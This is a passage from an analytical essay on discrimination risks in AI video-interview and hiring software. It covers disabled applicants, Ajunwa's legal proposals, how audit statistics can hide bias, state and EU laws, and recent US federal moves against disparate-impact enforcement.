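Some feared that software would penalise them for avoiding eye contact or speaking in an unusual tone, and described the strain of hiding their disabilities. Others objected to the format. A woman with dyslexia found it very hard to answer without a chance to correct herself. She contrasted this with an employer who had sent her the questions in advance. Another participant, who has periods of brain fog, needed an interviewer who could clarify questions. Several also relied on interviews to find out how a workplace treated disabled people,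 which is impossible when there is nobody to ask.

The complaints about facial analysis need some caution because participants were partly reacting to an obsolete product. The researchers gave HireVue as an example of software that analyses facial expressions, years after the company had announced it was dropping the practice. The complaints about time limits and clarification avoid this problem because they apply even if a person does the scoring. A qualitative study of 19 people can identify barriers that a comparison of average scores would miss, but it cannot show how often disabled applicants lose jobs because of AI interviews.

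In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit, a software company. She said Intuit had refused her request for human captioning for a HireVue interview, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring for the interview. If so, the case is poor evidence of algorithmic bias, but Intuit could still have broken the law by refusing the captions. It is unclear how far the complaint has progressed, and the EEOC does not publish the charges it receives.

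### Why is discrimination so hard to prove?

Ajunwa thinks US law makes applicants prove things they cannot find out. To prove disparate treatment, they need evidence of intent, which Ajunwa compares to a "smoking gun". To prove disparate impact, they need statistics about a specific hiring practice, and she says courts have been inconsistent about which statistics count. An applicant usually knows only that they were rejected. The employer and vendor have everyone else's results, and they can keep the workings of the software secret.

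Sometimes there may be no statistics that show the discrimination. Ajunwa describes a man in Massachusetts who could not finish an online application because the menu of graduation years did not go back far enough. Most hiring systems, she says, would keep no record of his attempt, so people excluded this way would never appear in the data. Ajunwa also blames a legal tradition of deferring to employers, which lets them choose people for something as vague as "cultural fit".

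The law helps applicants somewhat more than this suggests. An applicant can file a charge with the EEOC without statistics, and the agency can demand the employer's records. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, also lets applicants challenge a whole hiring process if they cannot separate its parts. But applicants need some reason to suspect discrimination, and many of those Ajunwa met did not know that software might be grading them.

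Disabled applicants can also use the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which prohibits tests that screen out people because of a disability, unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. One person's experience can be enough for a claim. A deaf applicant therefore does not have to show that deaf people as a group do badly, which would often be impossible with so few of them in an applicant pool. The ADA also requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested rather than an applicant's impaired speech or hearing, unless the test is meant to measure speech or hearing. Moss's *Screened Out OnScreen* examines how the ADA applies to software that screens video interviews. Applicants still need to find out that the software marked them down.

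### Discrimination per se

As a remedy, Ajunwa proposes a third kind of claim under Title VII, which she calls discrimination per se. An applicant would point to a feature of the hiring system that seems "egregiously discriminatory" towards a protected group. The employer would then have to use its audit results to prove that the feature has no disparate impact.

Ajunwa's 2020 version of the claim depended more on the employer's conduct. She argued, by analogy with tort law, which covers harms such as negligence, that an employer's failure to audit its hiring system and correct any disparate impact should count as prima facie evidence of intent to discriminate. A court would then presume intent unless the employer rebutted it. This is a large step, since an employer can neglect an audit through carelessness or lack of money without wanting to exclude anyone.

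Both versions put a burden on employers, particularly small ones that buy software they cannot inspect. Ajunwa's proposals to the EEOC partly address this. The employer could defeat the claim with good audit results, and the EEOC could develop its own tools and offer audits to companies. It also seems reasonable to ask the employer for evidence, since it chose the software and can demand data from the vendor.

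A bigger difficulty is that applicants would still have to identify the suspect feature. They could easily spot a menu of graduation years or a notice that software will analyse their faces. They would find it much harder to spot a language model's learned preference for certain phrases, because even the employer may be unaware of it. Discrimination per se would therefore help most against the crude features that Ajunwa criticises, and less against a biased transcript score.

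### What can audit statistics hide?

If employers can answer a claim with audit results, it matters how the auditor adds up the figures. Suppose an employer uses the same software for two jobs, and each job gets 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |
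| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 100% |

The software fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, against group B in job 1 and against group A in job 2. When the jobs are combined, both groups pass at a rate of 40%, so the software appears unbiased. But other people's success in job 2 doesn't help a member of group B who wanted job 1.

Sample size also matters. A gap between pass rates of 50% and 30% is unlikely to be chance with 100 applicants in each group, but it could easily be chance with ten, when five people pass in one group and three in the other.

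Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this kind of masking in real data. They studied about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths (80%) threshold.

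Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants in these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

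These data came from online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, not from video interviews, so they cannot show how often interview software produces similar gaps. They do show that gaps can arise without faces, voices or names, even when the vendor tries to remove bias from each model, as pymetrics did. For each job, pymetrics trained its software to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in its database, which is close to the "clone your best worker" approach that Ajunwa criticises. The study could not establish whether this training caused the gaps. It also had no measure of how well the games predicted performance, so it could not establish whether the employers had broken the law.

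Bommasani and colleagues also tested Ajunwa's 2021 concern that applicants might be "algorithmically blackballed" by several employers at once. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% every time, more than expected if each decision were independent. Some of those people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs, but in a simulation every one of the 939 applicants tested was recommended by at least some of the vendor's models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything.

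Audits of interview software can have the same weakness as the pooled figures. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2024) examined a test of adaptability for interns and new graduates, using data from applicants across the country between 2022 and 2024. Such an audit can detect a bias across the whole product. But if it combines applicants to different employers, a rejected applicant could not learn from a good result whether the test was fair for the job they wanted.

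## What rules does Ajunwa propose, and what does the law now require?

Ajunwa wants rules that apply before an employer uses hiring software, because discrimination by such software is hard to prove afterwards. Her proposals have become stricter over the years, and they are not entirely consistent.

### Rules on design

In her article on phrenology, Ajunwa starts from Reidenberg's Lex Informatica, the idea that design sets rules of conduct. The menu of graduation years that stopped an older man from applying illustrates this, because no manager had to reject him. If a design can exclude people, lawmakers can regulate it. Ajunwa wants them to look at what a system can do, whatever its makers or buyers intend.

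Under her proposal, the Uniform Guidelines would govern which information the software may collect and score. She bases the rules for sharing interview data on "privacy as trade secrecy," an idea from Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley. Someone who learns a trade secret for one purpose generally may not use it for another or pass it on without permission. By analogy, an applicant who records an interview for a warehouse job would be allowing the employer to use it only to assess them for that job.

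The vendor would then need permission to show the video to a second employer, and perhaps to train its models on it. A restriction on training could greatly affect HireVue, which tuned its language models on applicants' transcripts. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, Ajunwa (2021) had already quoted the writer Dan Lyons's warning that HireVue was building a psychological database tied to applicants' names and work histories.

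The Guidelines are a weaker basis for this plan than Ajunwa suggests. They require validation only when a hiring process has an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group. A facial score that didn't predict job performance would satisfy them if it rejected every group at similar rates. The Guidelines also don't cover age or disability.

The rule that Ajunwa proposed to the EEOC is much stricter, requiring all three kinds of validity for every variable, while the Guidelines let an employer rely on one. Its effect depends on whether "variable" means a finished score or each feature used to calculate it. A vendor might be able to produce all three kinds of evidence for a finished score in problem solving, for example. But HireVue calculates that score from numerical features of the transcript, and a single feature may not correspond to anything a psychologist could name. If each feature needed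 all three kinds of validity, the rule would prohibit most transcript scoring, which has better evidence behind it than the scoring of faces.

### Would a tool that passed validation be allowed?

In her auditing article, Ajunwa said she was arguing neither for nor against automated hiring. She believed employers owe applicants a duty of care, which means auditing their hiring software regularly and keeping the records needed for an audit. She proposed internal audits and a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark" that a government agency or private body would award after an external audit. She also saw a role for collective bargaining over the data employers use.

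By 2023 Ajunwa was calling for stricter rules. She told the EEOC that internal audits were not enough and that it should require external ones, either doing them itself or certifying firms to do them. She also said that hiring systems should have to keep records of attempted as well as completed applications, and that automated video interviewing with facial analysis and emotion detection should be banned.

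In her *WIRED* article that May, she wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to ban the sale of systems that claim to read emotion. She also wanted it to regulate marketing claims about AI hiring systems, in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A sales ban would apply to vendors, whereas the EEOC mostly deals with employers.

A validation rule would allow a face-scoring tool that turned out to work, but a ban would not. Ajunwa doesn't resolve this conflict. The ban is not among the four numbered proposals in her EEOC statement. In the fourth, on the Uniform Guidelines, she writes only that validation "would dissuade" the use of facial analysis for emotion recognition, which implies that such analysis would still be legal.

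The ban and the validation rule fit together best if the ban covers faces and inferred emotions and the validation rule covers transcripts. A ban is simpler to enforce, because an inspector needs to check only what the software analyses, not the statistics. Ajunwa also has a reason to ban some tools that work, since she wrote in 2021 that a hiring system's effectiveness is a "secondary concern" for antidiscrimination law. The main drawback is that vendors could rename their products, for example by selling a banned happiness score as a measure of "engagement".

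Ajunwa also asked the EEOC to do more than it legally could. Title VII lets the agency issue procedural regulations, but not binding rules about what counts as discrimination. Mandatory audits, a ban and her new claim of discrimination per se would probably need an act of Congress.

### The Illinois video interview law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* was the first US state law on the subject. It took effect in January 2020, a month before Ajunwa testified to the House. It applies to employers who ask applicants for jobs based in Illinois to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. Its main requirements are:

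- Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse it, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent.
- The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant.
- If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and instruct everyone else who has a copy to do the same.
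- An employer that relies solely on AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of those who do and do not get one, and of those hired. The state's commerce department receives these figures every year and must report whether they reveal racial bias. Legislators added this duty from 2022.

Legislators changed the bill in two important ways before passing it. According to LegiScan's *IL HB2557*, the bill originally required written consent and written notice about analysis of "facial expressions". The Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the section that became law, doesn't require the notice to be in writing, which makes the law weaker. It also refers to analysis of the "video interview", which has helped the law last because a law about facial expressions would not have covered HireVue's current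 product.

The duty to give notice directly addresses Ajunwa's complaint that some candidates don't know software may grade them. The requirement to get consent helps candidates less. The employer may not use AI to evaluate someone who refuses, but it does not have to offer that person another kind of interview, so refusing may end the application. Ajunwa also seems sceptical of consent, as her EEOC statement cites Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog's article *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*.

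The Act is also weak because it doesn't define artificial intelligence, set a penalty or give applicants an express right to sue. Employers don't have to show that the software measures anything useful, so they could comply by telling applicants how it will judge them and getting their consent, even if the method doesn't work.

The reporting duty is easy to avoid. An employer does not rely "solely" on AI if a recruiter sees the scores and then makes the final choice, which is how vendors generally describe the use of their products. The reports also omit sex, disability and accent. The right to deletion protects privacy but conflicts with Ajunwa's wish for full records, because an applicant who has the video erased may lose the best evidence of how the software treated them.

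It is unclear how the Act applies to conversational interviewers. The Act covers recorded video, so it probably doesn't apply to those that use telephone or text chat.

### Other laws on faces and hiring software

Illinois has since passed a stronger law, an amendment to its Human Rights Act that has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers AI in recruitment, hiring and promotion. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, an employer's use of AI must not result in discrimination, intentional or not, and employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. They must also tell applicants when they use AI in these decisions, under rules that the state's human rights department is expected to write. Unlike the video interview law, the Human Rights Act lets people file charges and sue. The amendment is probably the most useful of these laws for an applicant with a low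 transcript score, but they would still need evidence that the software treated their group worse.

Applicants have put more pressure on HireVue through a third Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting data such as a scan of face geometry or a voiceprint, and lets individuals sue for damages. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, filed in January 2022, applicants alleged that HireVue had broken this law by analysing their faces. In February 2024, the court allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

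In November 2025, HireVue again failed to get the case dismissed. Two months later, the three remaining applicants dropped it by agreement with the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether HireVue had broken the law. Even if the applicants had won, the ruling would have been about consent and data handling, and HireVue could have kept scoring faces if it met those requirements.

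Since October 2020, Maryland has barred employers from using a facial recognition service to create a "facial template" during a job interview unless the applicant consents by signing a plainly worded waiver. The law defines facial recognition as technology for recognising or persistently tracking people, so it may not cover software that scores a smile without trying to recognise anyone. It certainly doesn't cover transcript scoring.

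New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to the external audits Ajunwa proposes. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year and publish a summary. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool can pass even if it predicts nothing about job performance.

The European Union has gone furthest towards the ban that Ajunwa wants. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The clause does not mention job applicants, but the European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" to include recruitment. The guidelines do not bind courts, though it would be odd to protect employees but not applicants.

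The European ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not apply to transcripts. Personality is not an emotion, so a product like Hickman and colleagues' models, which used facial movements to assess personality without labelling any feeling, might also be outside the ban. Recruitment software also comes under the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

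### HireVue and the Federal Trade Commission

EPIC's 2019 complaint to the FTC accused HireVue of breaking the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It alleged that HireVue was using facial recognition while denying it, and had not shown that its assessments were accurate, reliable or fair. The FTC never announced any action against HireVue over the complaint. HireVue dropped facial analysis anyway. The complaint may have contributed to the bad publicity, but the company's decision did not bind its competitors.

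Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the FTC has since decided to stop pursuing discrimination cases without evidence of intent. The agency believes such cases exceed its powers and effectively make companies base decisions on race. This change affects Ajunwa's proposal to regulate marketing less than her other ideas, because a vendor's false claim that its software can detect honesty is deceptive whether or not the software disadvantages any group.

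### The federal turn against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to move away from disparate impact enforcement. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, leaving those workers to sue for themselves. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach was constitutional. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

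The Office's main argument is that an employer that fears a lawsuit has an incentive to adjust its results by race, because almost every hiring method affects some group more than another. The Office gives the example of New Haven, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In the Office's view, the government may not push employers into racial decisions that it could not constitutionally make itself.

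It therefore interprets disparate impact as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. Applicants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

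Under this standard, HireVue's transcript scores would pass easily. For a sales job, even a score for smiling might pass, because an employer could plausibly say that customers like friendly staff.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when Ajunwa testified in 2023, rejects the Office's reasoning. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) points out that the law protects people of every race and both sexes and forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact. An employer can keep a test that is related to the job if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She also objects to the administration's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision about drawing an electoral district by race, which she considers a different matter from race-neutral hiring rules.

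Her practical argument is that disparate impact law gives employers a reason to check whether their tests work. In 2021 the EEOC used that law against a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test, without evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. Burrows fears that AI tools will screen out capable people in the same way, "quietly and at scale".

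Burrows has the better argument about the statute. Congress wrote in 1991 that once an applicant proves a disparate impact, the employer must "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour.

The Office of Legal Counsel does have a point about incentives. HireVue, for example, penalizes its models during training for score gaps between groups. Critics of biased software would normally welcome this, but the Office considers even neutral-looking measures to be intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a vendor that follows Ajunwa's advice to find and correct disparities could be committing intentional discrimination.

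The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), it does not amend Title VII or end disparate impact claims by private individuals or under state law. It also does not address age discrimination law or the Americans with Disabilities Act. Applicants can still sue, but they have lost much of the federal government's help, which matters because few people can investigate an employer's software on their own.

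### Are the Uniform Guidelines still in force?

The Guidelines still appear to be in force in December 2026, though probably not for long. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel described them as "still in effect" but concluded that their validation requirements were unlawful. It objected in particular to the paperwork, counting 34 essential documentation items for criterion validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. An employer that had to document all three types of validity, as Ajunwa proposes, would need to provide 78 items, although some overlap.

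The EEOC then put repeal of the Guidelines on its regulatory agenda. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the agenda as a statement of intent that does not itself change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has since sent its proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review.

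After repeal, Title VII would still require employers to justify a test that has a disparate impact, but they would lose the federal government's detailed account of how to do so. Repeal would also remove the government's instruction to keep records of how their tests affect different groups. Ajunwa's audits would need such records.

Other federal data may also disappear. Connor Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and type of job. Because these reports cover only current employees, they can't show how interview software treats applicants, but they could help investigators decide which employers to examine.

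The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has already removed the Guidelines from its own regulations but kept its requirements that hiring methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. Congress or a state could apply a similar rule to private employers and require evidence of validity for every interview score, whether or not any group does worse. Employers could comply without counting anyone by race, so the rule would avoid the administration's main constitutional objection. It would also suit Ajunwa's purpose better than the Guidelines do, because it would ban a useless score even if the score were equally useless for everyone.
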